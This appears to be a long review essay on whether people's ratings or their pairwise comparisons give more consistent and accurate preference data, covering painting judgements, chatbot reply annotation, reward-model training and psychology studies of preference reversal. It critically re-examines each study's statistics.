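Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare the same items. Their dataset, PPaint, covers 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists per category, 15 in all, judged the paintings on brush technique, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

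The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, producing 3,750 ratings. After two days' rest, they saw pairs of paintings from the same category and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category on the same five qualities, producing 45,900 comparisons. To rank the paintings from one expert's comparisons, Zhao and colleagues used the chess rating system Elo. A painting gains points when it wins a comparison, and gains more when it beats a highly rated painting.

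| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Split-half correlation | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Groups of a good, a medium and a poor painting in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Agreement of each expert with the panel on the order of pairs | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Comparisons did better than ratings on every measure, and Kendall's W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colouring, which supports Rastogi and colleagues' suggestion that format matters more for subjective judgements. The ordering of good, medium and poor paintings is the closest to a test of accuracy. But experts set the three tiers through discussion, so any convention that specialists in Chinese painting share would affect both the tiers and the answers.

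The two values of W correspond to average correlations between experts of 0.74 and 0.62. However, each expert rated a painting only once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others, so many of her random errors average out in the ranking from comparisons and none do in the ranking from ratings.

This averaging could explain the whole gap. Random errors multiply the correlation between two people's answers by the correlation each person's answers would have with their own on a second attempt. If that self-correlation were 0.84 for ratings and nearly 1 for rankings based on dozens of comparisons, experts whose opinions were the same in both formats would produce correlations of 0.62 and 0.74. A self-correlation of 0.84 would be quite good for a five-point scale.

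Zhao and colleagues ran two controls, which they describe as equalising the number of judgements and the number of annotators.

| Control | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same 612 pairs: Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Same 612 pairs: all five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| One expert's ranking against the full panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Three experts' ranking against the full panel's | 0.947 | 0.910 |

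In the first control, each expert's ratings were converted into a win, loss or tie for the same 612 pairs. Agreement was then measured pair by pair with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. This control gives the better evidence for comparisons because it sets each comparison against two ratings, without averaging. But it equalises only the number of pairs and not the number of human judgements, since 50 ratings are enough to order all 612 pairs.

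Ties probably explain part of the difference in kappa. Someone who sorts 50 paintings into five levels must leave at least 18% of all possible pairs tied, however well she can tell the paintings apart. When comparing pairs, some experts never declared a tie, and none declared ties for more than 26% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa penalizes a tie against a win as much as two opposite wins, so a coarse scale lowers it. A ten-point scale might have narrowed the gap.

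The second control gives each format the same number of experts but not the same number of judgements, since each expert still makes 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings per quality. It shows that an expert's comparisons give a more stable ranking than an expert's ratings, which is unsurprising because the experts spent about 7 hours on ratings altogether and 108 hours on comparisons.

Ratings may well have given more consistent results per hour of expert time. Three experts' ratings took around an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons. This somewhat favors ratings, because three experts make up more of the full panel than one does. A fairer test would cut the comparisons to about 50 per expert, or have experts rate each painting a dozen times.

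The order of the tasks also favoured comparisons, because the experts always rated the paintings first and so already knew them when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two days' rest may not have removed this advantage. However, they helped the raters by letting them consult example paintings for the score levels throughout the session.

The researchers also showed each expert 30 pairs twice, and the experts gave the same answer both times on 78% to 93% of them. If we ignore ties and treat errors as random and independent, this implies error rates from about 12% down to 4%. Five experts who shared the same taste and each erred 12% of the time would all agree on just over half of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 42%. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably a stable difference of opinion, which no response format should remove.

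### What comparisons leave out

The experts compared paintings only within categories, so their comparisons couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Even within a category, comparisons don't fix a zero point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding ten points to every painting's score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the same answers could come from a collection of good paintings or a collection of bad ones.

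Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to fix the scale. The ratings were hard to use directly, because the experts had very different habits. The average score they gave ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The researchers therefore selected a few paintings, between three and six for each combination of category and quality, on whose scores the experts agreed closely. These anchors had scores near 2, 3 or 4. After each pass through the comparisons, the software moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards the position its rating implied. A final formula converted each painting's position $q_i$ into a score between 1 and 5:

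$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq_i + b)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the anchors from all categories.

As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without. This shows that the choice of method matters little once the scale is fixed, but the scores could still be wrong, because both methods used the same answers and anchors.

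A household robot can pick the best of several passes through a corridor without a fixed scale, but it needs one to decide whether the best pass is good enough or whether to wait until the corridor is empty.

### Image quality and translation

Comparisons can also be quicker than ratings if there are few items. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of Four Subjective Methods for Image Quality Assessment*, had people judge images in four ways: rating one image alone, rating it alongside a reference, choosing the better of two, and marking how much two images differed in quality. Choosing the better of two gave the smallest measurement variance and took the least time for a moderate number of images. With PPaint, comparisons took fifteen times as long as ratings, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, from 10 pairs for five images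 to 1,225 for 50 paintings.

The image study calls the method with the smallest variance the most accurate, but the smallest variance shows only that the method is the most consistent.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in translation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Annotators agreed more when they judged two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. This isn't necessarily due to the form of the answer, because seeing a second translation may have drawn the side-by-side annotators' attention to the same errors.

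### Do ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies disagree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report that ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot replies implied different preferences about 60% of the time. They took 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Some Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each reply from 1 to 7, while others compared the replies in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers answered each question, and Bansal and colleagues combined the answers of three of them. They then converted each pair's ratings into a preference for one reply or a tie, and checked whether this matched the comparison.

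| | Compared as equal | First reply won comparison | Second reply won comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal ratings** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **First reply rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Second reply rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the three diagonal cells. The other 59.4% count as inconsistent, but most of these were ties in one format and not the other (45% of all pairs). The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

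Many of these ties come from how the researchers processed the ratings. Two replies with average scores of 5.6 and 6.3 tie if both averages are rounded to the nearest whole number, as Bansal and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper. Someone comparing the same two replies can easily prefer one, and it would be odd to say that her preference contradicts the tied ratings.

Ratings and comparisons still disagree when ties are left out. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of pairs, compared with about half if the choices were random. Some of this disagreement must be between people, because 13 workers gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons. (Zhao and colleagues cite the study as if the same annotators had done both.)

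Bansal and colleagues provide a benchmark for this, although they don't use it as one. They measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others who compared the same pair, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring the match between ratings and comparisons the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. Agreement was poor in both cases, since unrelated answers with the same proportions of ties would score 56%.

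The benchmark is an imperfect match because it uses one person's answer on one side, while the test of formats uses the combined answers of three people on both sides. Combined answers should be less noisy, so if format had no effect, we would expect agreement somewhat above 62.7%. Format may therefore have had an effect, but the 60% figure greatly overstates it.

In another version, annotators saw both replies together and rated each on the same seven-point scale. Their ratings implied a different preference from the separate ratings in 58% of cases, almost the same rate as for comparisons. If this is more than noise, it suggests that seeing the second reply matters more than whether people answer with a score or a choice. Collecting the separate ratings again from new people, and counting how often the two sets of separate ratings disagree, would show how much is noise.

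Bansal and colleagues favour the explanation that people apply different standards in each format. They asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, those who compared two replies chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the replies separately marked the dense one down for ignoring the instructions. If individuals changed their standards between formats, this would resemble the preference reversals that psychologists have found in choices between gambles. But these few explanations came from different people, so they can't establish that any individual did.

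The researchers also found that the format of the final evaluation affected which language model looked better. They trained one reward function on ratings by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons. Each reward function picked the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B, and human annotators judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When the annotators compared replies, the reward function trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the annotators rated replies, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

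With 553 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points. The difference between 4.3 and 5.0 is therefore negligible, and the one between 11.2 and 5.3 is only about twice its standard error. The results suggest that an improvement shows up in comparisons but not in ratings, perhaps because ratings produce more ties. They don't clearly show that each format favours reward functions trained on answers in that format.

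### Training reward functions on both kinds of answer

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators give both ratings and comparisons. Annotators saw a prompt with two replies and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better reply and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call the replies equal, but they could reject both. Three to five people judged most pairs.

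Ratings and comparisons matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This contrasts sharply with the results of Bansal and colleagues, but the annotators chose between the replies just after scoring them, so they may have picked the one with the higher score to avoid contradicting themselves. The researchers also removed outliers and averaged the answers before calculating the correlation.

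Wang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had an overall preference, and concluded that comparisons can separate replies that a five-point scale can't. That is plausible, but guessing could produce a similar figure. They calculated the overall preference by averaging the three most similar answers for each pair and rounding the result. If nobody could tell the replies apart and everyone picked one at random as "slightly better", three annotators would all choose the same reply a quarter of the time, and otherwise the average would round to zero. With five annotators, at least three would always choose the same reply, so every pair would have an overall preference.

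The same selection raises the measured agreement. Agreement between annotators' raw preferences was 0.489 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar answers and dropped pairs on which these still differed widely, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. They note that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. But agreement that comes from discarding disagreement isn't evidence that the remaining answers are accurate, or that one format is more consistent than another.

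The main experiment tested which kind of answer trains a better reward function. Wang and colleagues trained each reward function from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward function must score a good reply above a worse one.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
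| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |

The best reward function trained on ratings and the best one trained on comparisons were effectively equal, given that each score has a standard error of about half a point or more. Comparisons did a little worse when training used only which reply won, but most of that gap disappeared when training gave more weight to strong preferences. These small differences fit the earlier calculation that a plain comparison loses information by discarding how much better one reply is. Wang and colleagues also found in early trials that comparisons derived from ratings were a poor substitute for comparisons people made directly.

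This is a better test than agreement, because some RewardBench tasks have correct answers, such as whether a piece of code works. But it tests the whole training process, not just the annotators. Before training on the comparisons, the researchers removed roughly 30% of pairs because annotators disagreed or had no overall preference. The choice of format should matter most for these pairs. The experiment therefore shows that carefully filtered comparisons and ratings can be about equally useful, but it doesn't show which format people answer more accurately when the choice is close.

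### The same words read and heard

How items are presented can also change people's answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts with two chatbot replies each and randomly assigned people to read the replies or hear them spoken by a synthetic voice. Both groups used the same response format, moving a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" for each reply and then choosing the better one or declaring a tie. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each reply had about nine ratings in each group.

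Ratings were fairly consistent within both groups, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from the replies rather than the raters. For the average of nine people's ratings, it was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Yet the two groups' average ratings favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what would be expected by chance.

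Broukhim and colleagues split each group in half and checked how often the halves favoured the same reply. On a subset of 30 prompts, the halves agreed 54% of the time in the text group and 56% in the audio group, hardly more often than the two groups agreed with each other. These figures are probably somewhat too low as a benchmark, because each half contained only a few raters and people were less consistent on these prompts than on the full set. Even so, the 53% agreement between the groups could be due largely to noise rather than to listening changing people's preferences.

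The intraclass correlations don't reflect this noise because they are calculated across all 200 replies. People can agree that replies to one prompt are generally better than replies to another, which raises the correlation, and still disagree about which of two replies to the same prompt is better. Reward learning for chatbots usually depends on judgements between replies to the same prompt.

A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence that presentation matters. It showed no overall shift towards either reply, but the difference between text and audio varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain. The most extreme case was a request for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred a reply with three facts to a reply with one by 82 to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. In general, both groups rated longer replies higher,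 but the effect was weaker for audio. Readers can see how long a reply is before they judge its content, so length may be a shared shortcut that makes people agree without making them more accurate.

Presentation also affected how ratings corresponded to choices. When readers chose a winner, they had rated the two replies 42 points apart on average, compared with 28 points for listeners. A designer who treats any gap below a fixed threshold as a tie would therefore discard more real preferences from listeners than from readers. Listeners' ratings were further apart when the voice was more expressive, so part of the difference may come from flat delivery rather than listening itself.

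### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many annotations reflect real preferences, and looked for direct evidence in two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as involving content on which nobody could plausibly have a preference, and 14 as involving content that people could reasonably judge in more than one way.

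These cases illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a request, gives a better idea. On three pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person scored a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

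The most striking result in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. "Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here, though. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her scores}}$$

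The ratio is low for someone who gives every privacy request the same score and high for someone who carefully separates trivial requests from serious ones, even if she would give the same scores again next week. The measure can therefore penalise people for distinguishing between requests.

Annotators with low ratios also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers read this as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. Another possibility is that people who consider a whole topic dangerous give everything in it a high score. If so, removing the annotators with high ratios would shift the verdicts towards one view of harm without making the answers more accurate.

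The size of the effect is uncertain too. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and reported in their appendix that the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when they used only people with low ratios, and for 11 when they used only people with high ratios. These counts are hard to match to the 18.6%, and selecting the supposedly less reliable half also changed many verdicts. With only five people on a panel, some close verdicts will change whoever is on it.

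All the annotations in this analysis are ratings, so it can't show whether comparisons would be more stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that comparing two concrete replies may sometimes be more direct than answering an abstract question about values. But a forced choice can hide the absence of a preference. Someone with no opinion about two greetings might rate them 10 one day and 100 another, and a researcher would notice the inconsistency. If the same person has to choose between the greetings, the answer looks like any other, and they will repeat it half the time by chance.

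## Experiments in which the question changes the answer

Someone with no opinion contradicts herself at random, and her answers average out to indifference. Other people answer each of two questions consistently, but their answers to one question rank the options in the opposite order from their answers to the other.

The best-known examples come from the gambling experiments in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One student considered two bets on a roulette wheel. Bet A had an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B had a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. He chose B over A three times. But when he named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he asked for 500, 650 and 550 points for A and only 400 each time for B. When interviewed afterwards, he said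 he was satisfied with these answers.

His prices average 567 for A and 400 for B, yet he chooses B, and another hundred rounds would probably only confirm both results. If a robot pooled both kinds of answer, its conclusion would depend on how many of each it had collected. If he has a stable preference, at least one format must be shifting his answers systematically. To say which format is more accurate, we need a standard that doesn't come from either. The average payoffs (385 points for A and 386 for B) don't provide one, because they are nearly equal and people can reasonably differ in how much risk they like.

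### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In the first experiment, 173 students considered pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named a selling price for each. In a second experiment, 66 students named the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In a third, 14 students played for real money and gave every answer three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and encouraged them to change any that didn't reflect their true feelings.

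| | Selling prices, imaginary money | Buying prices, imaginary money | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet chosen | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Safe bet priced higher | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Reversals after choosing the safe bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Reversals after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Random error can't easily produce this pattern. Suppose a share $p$ of people truly prefer the safe bet, and everyone answers wrongly with probability $r$ in a given format. The share of answers that favour the safe bet is then

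$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1-2r)$$

If people are right more often than wrong, errors can move the share who favour the safe bet towards one half but not past it. Yet in all three experiments, people chose the safe bet more than half the time and priced it higher less than half the time. In the first experiment they chose it 51% of the time, which could be guessing, but students who reversed rated their choices of the safe bet as strongly as students who didn't (3.10 and 3.06 on a four-point scale). Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a similar model of random error and rejected it for all three experiments.

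They argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. To price the safe bet, someone who starts at $4 needs to come down by only five cents. To price the long shot, she starts at $16 and should come down by about $12 to reach the average payoff. If she stops at $8, she has priced the long shot at twice the safe bet. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots were $3.56 above their average payoffs, while those for safe bets were seven cents below.

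The second experiment supports this explanation, because one feature of the bets predicted choices and another predicted prices. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across 49 pairs), but the difference in losses did not affect how people priced one bet relative to the other. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (0.55), but the prize ratio had almost no correlation with choices (−0.03).

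Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later built a more general principle, scale compatibility, into their account of these reversals. People give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the prize counts for more in a price than in a choice. As a simple illustration, ignore the losses and suppose people score a bet as

$$\ln(\text{chance of winning}) + w\,\ln(\text{prize})$$

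where $w$ is the weight on the prize. The long shot scores higher than the safe bet if $w$ exceeds 0.79. Someone who gives the prize a weight of 0.7 when choosing and 1.0 when pricing will therefore choose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot. If a household robot asked the resident how many seconds of delay she would accept to avoid a fast pass, scale compatibility predicts that she would give more weight to time than if she simply chose between a fast pass and a slow one.

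### Whether the reversal survives

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals resulted from poor experiments, and tried to make the reversals disappear in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They considered thirteen explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, indifference, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. Reversals persisted even when they paid people according to their answers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino gamblers in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average. Later studies have generally replicated the effect.

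Economists also argued that the procedure meant to reward honest prices might cause reversals. In that procedure, the experimenter draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least as high as the person's price. Some theories of choice under risk imply that people can do better by naming a price other than their honest one. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided the problem in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by using prices only to determine which bet a person would play, and reversals remained common.

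The experimenters also compared each bet with a sure amount of cash. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $8, but chooses the safe bet over the long shot. She is then offered $5 in place of each bet. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, her choice shows that $8 was too high. If she keeps the long shot but takes the $5 over the safe bet, her choices are circular, because she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. About two thirds of reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth came from circular choices.

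This diagnosis attributes the inconsistency mostly to prices, but it doesn't prove that choices are accurate. Prices count as too high here because they disagree with choices, so choices are already the standard. Someone who trusted prices more could equally say that people undervalue the long shot when choosing. Most choices weren't circular, which is a reason to use them, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

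The interviews after the real-money experiment don't show which format people trusted on reflection either. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them. The student with bets A and B, for instance, would buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, which he prefers, and sell B back for 400, losing 150 points each time. Two students refused to change anything. The experimenters don't report whether the other nine changed their choices or their prices.

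Many psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of recalling them. One of the students explained that he had considered the odds when choosing and the points when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". If he had no ranking of the bets until someone asked for one, neither format can be a more accurate measure of it. Not every preference is constructed, since nobody's preference for winning $4 over losing $4 would reverse between formats. Construction matters most when people must trade one feature against another in an unfamiliar situation, such as a robot's speed against the fright it causes.

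### Seeing one item or two

Changing how many items people see at once can reverse how they rank them, even if the response format stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | Smaller, like new | Larger, torn cover |
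|---|---|---|
| Each person sees one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Each person sees both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee attributes the reversal to some features being hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries lets people judge the number of entries. People answered with a price in both conditions, so scale compatibility can't explain the reversal. Differences between comparisons and ratings in reward learning may likewise come from seeing a second item, and the chatbot results of Bansal and colleagues are tentative evidence for this.

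A related effect has replicated. In a 1998 experiment, Hsee found that people judged a friend more generous for giving a $45 scarf than a $55 coat when each person heard about only one gift. The scarf was expensive for a scarf, while the coat was cheap for a coat. Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the same effect in 2018. But it tested only separate judgements, so it doesn't show that the preference reverses when people judge both gifts together.

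For the dictionaries, the joint judgement seems more trustworthy, because a buyer who understood the number of entries would presumably want more of them. However, seeing two items together can exaggerate differences that won't matter later. A resident watching two passes side by side may clearly prefer 0.60 metres per second to 0.65, although she would never notice the difference when the robot passed her in the corridor. Separate judgements are closer to how she will experience the robot, but they show her less about the alternatives.

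### Choosing one or rejecting the other

If someone must take one of two options, choosing one is logically the same as rejecting the other, but Eldar Shafir reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) that people treat the two tasks differently. In one problem, participants decided which parent should have custody of a child. Parent A was average in most respects. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of the participants asked which parent to award custody, 64% picked B, as did 55% of those asked which parent to deny it.

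These shares add up to 119%, but would add up to 100% if the tasks were equivalent. Shafir found totals above 100% for the "enriched" option, the one with more good and more bad features, in all eight of his problems. He proposed that people look for good features when choosing and for bad ones when rejecting.

In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people and found no overall effect. The average standardised difference was −0.01, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 in the original. They report that the effect appeared in two problems, reversed in two and was absent in four. The table gives the seven problems that had two options.

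| Problem | Enriched option's total, 1993 | Total, 2021 | Chose it, 2021 | Kept it when rejecting, 2021 | Predicted to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 102% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| Holiday | 115% | 96% | 44% | 49% | 47% |
| Course | 110% | 95% | 55% | 59% | 52% |
| First lottery | 125% | 113% | 82% | 69% | 67% |
| Second lottery | 117% | 119% | 85% | 67% | 69% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% | 56% | 53% | 53% |
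| Election | 113% | 80% | 9% | 29% | 28% |

The other problem that Chandrashekar and colleagues count as showing the opposite effect is the eighth, which has three lotteries. Everyone in the rejecting group rejected two lotteries, but the published rejection shares add up to 100%, so they seem to include only one rejection per person. Leaving out the second rejection would lower the enriched lottery's total whether or not the effect existed.

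In the other problems, people ended up with popular options less often when rejecting than when choosing, and with the unpopular election candidate more often. Chandrashekar and colleagues take this as support for the accentuation hypothesis, which says that choosing requires more justification than rejecting, so differences between options matter more when people choose. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) also favours this account.

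Simple mistakes would produce almost the same pattern. The last column of the table shows what would happen if both groups had the same preferences, but 23% of those asked to reject an option mistakenly rejected the one they preferred. If a share $c$ of people choose an option, the predicted share who keep it when asked to reject one is $0.77c + 0.23(1-c)$. A single error rate, fitted to the results, gives predictions within three percentage points for six of the seven problems. If mistakes explain the difference, choosing is the more accurate format, and people need not be constructing different preferences for each question.

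But mistakes can't explain a newer result. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) argue that the old problems no longer test the original idea because attitudes have changed. In their surveys, people rated several of Parent A's supposedly neutral features, such as average working hours, as clearly good. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new custody problems with updated features. In the first, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it to that parent, for a total of 128%. Random errors can't produce majorities for both awarding and denying custody. The second problem, with 564 participants, gave a total of 119%.

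The results from the original set of problems therefore did not replicate, and neither did the result from the custody problem in Many Labs 2. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a database of replications, records a small effect in the opposite direction for that study. The original effect occurs with some carefully selected options. Designers shouldn't expect it in general, but they have good reason to avoid asking people which option to reject, because this wording may still cause more mistakes.

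### Three rules for judging a path

In bets and custody cases, nobody knows what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed this uncertainty by teaching participants how a delivery game was scored, then studied how people turn known rewards into preferences. Participants compared short paths, called segments, and each path could be judged by three rules.

Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the path. Regret measures how much the driver's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. Change in expected return counts the rewards within the path and how much the vehicle's prospects improved or worsened by the end of it. Formally,

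$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V^*(s)$ is the average future score from position $s$ with perfect driving, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same average if the driver first makes move $a$. People prefer a higher partial return, a higher change in expected return, or a lower regret, depending on which rule they follow.

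In the delivery game, each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose the vehicle can collect each coin only once and starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible score is 45. On one three-move path, the vehicle moves away from the destination and collects two coins. On the other, it moves three steps straight towards the destination.

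| | Partial return | Best future score from the end | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, wrong direction | −1 | 42 | 4 | −4 |
| No coins, right direction | −3 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who follows partial return prefers the first path, and someone who follows either of the other rules prefers the second. Under the standard choice model with $\beta = 1$, the first person picks the coins 88% of the time, and the second picks the right direction 98% of the time. A robot that assumes the wrong rule would treat a careful answer as a mistake.

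Regret and change in expected return always agree when moves have predictable results, but can differ when luck is involved. In another version of the game, tunnels send the vehicle to a random exit. Suppose the vehicle is ten moves from the destination, with a best average score of 40. It enters a tunnel worth 30 on average, because one exit leads to a collision with a sheep, but happens to come out one move from the destination. Its regret is 10, yet its expected return has risen by 9. If it had instead driven one move closer, its regret and its change in expected return would both have been zero. The tunnel is therefore the worse move by regret but the better one by change in expected return.

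### Displays, training and wording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow a particular rule when stating preferences. First, they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. Second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and base their preferences on it, with practice and feedback. Third, they changed only the wording of the question. Each method had a control group that did not receive it.

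The table shows how often answers matched the option that the target rule ranks higher. The significance column refers to the main test, which checked whether the answers were more probable under that rule than the control group's answers were.

| Method | Target rule | People (method / control) | Control group | With the method | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
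| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
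| Wording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Wording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

Displaying the quantities had a large effect, but designers can't do this without already knowing the reward function. Training is feasible and also worked well in the game where people had learned the rule. However, the trained groups also got a different question. The researchers asked one of them "Which path has the highest score so far?" and asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of training and explicit instructions.

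In the wording experiment, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret. With tunnels, neither alternative wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage answers based on change in expected return, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

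The training and wording results also come from very few people. The roughly 440 answers in each wording group came from nine participants, and the researchers treated these answers as independent in their tests. One participant who read the question unusually could noticeably affect a group's result. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first wording experiment, mostly for failing checks that they understood the game and were paying attention. The remaining people may have responded to wording more carefully than typical annotators would.

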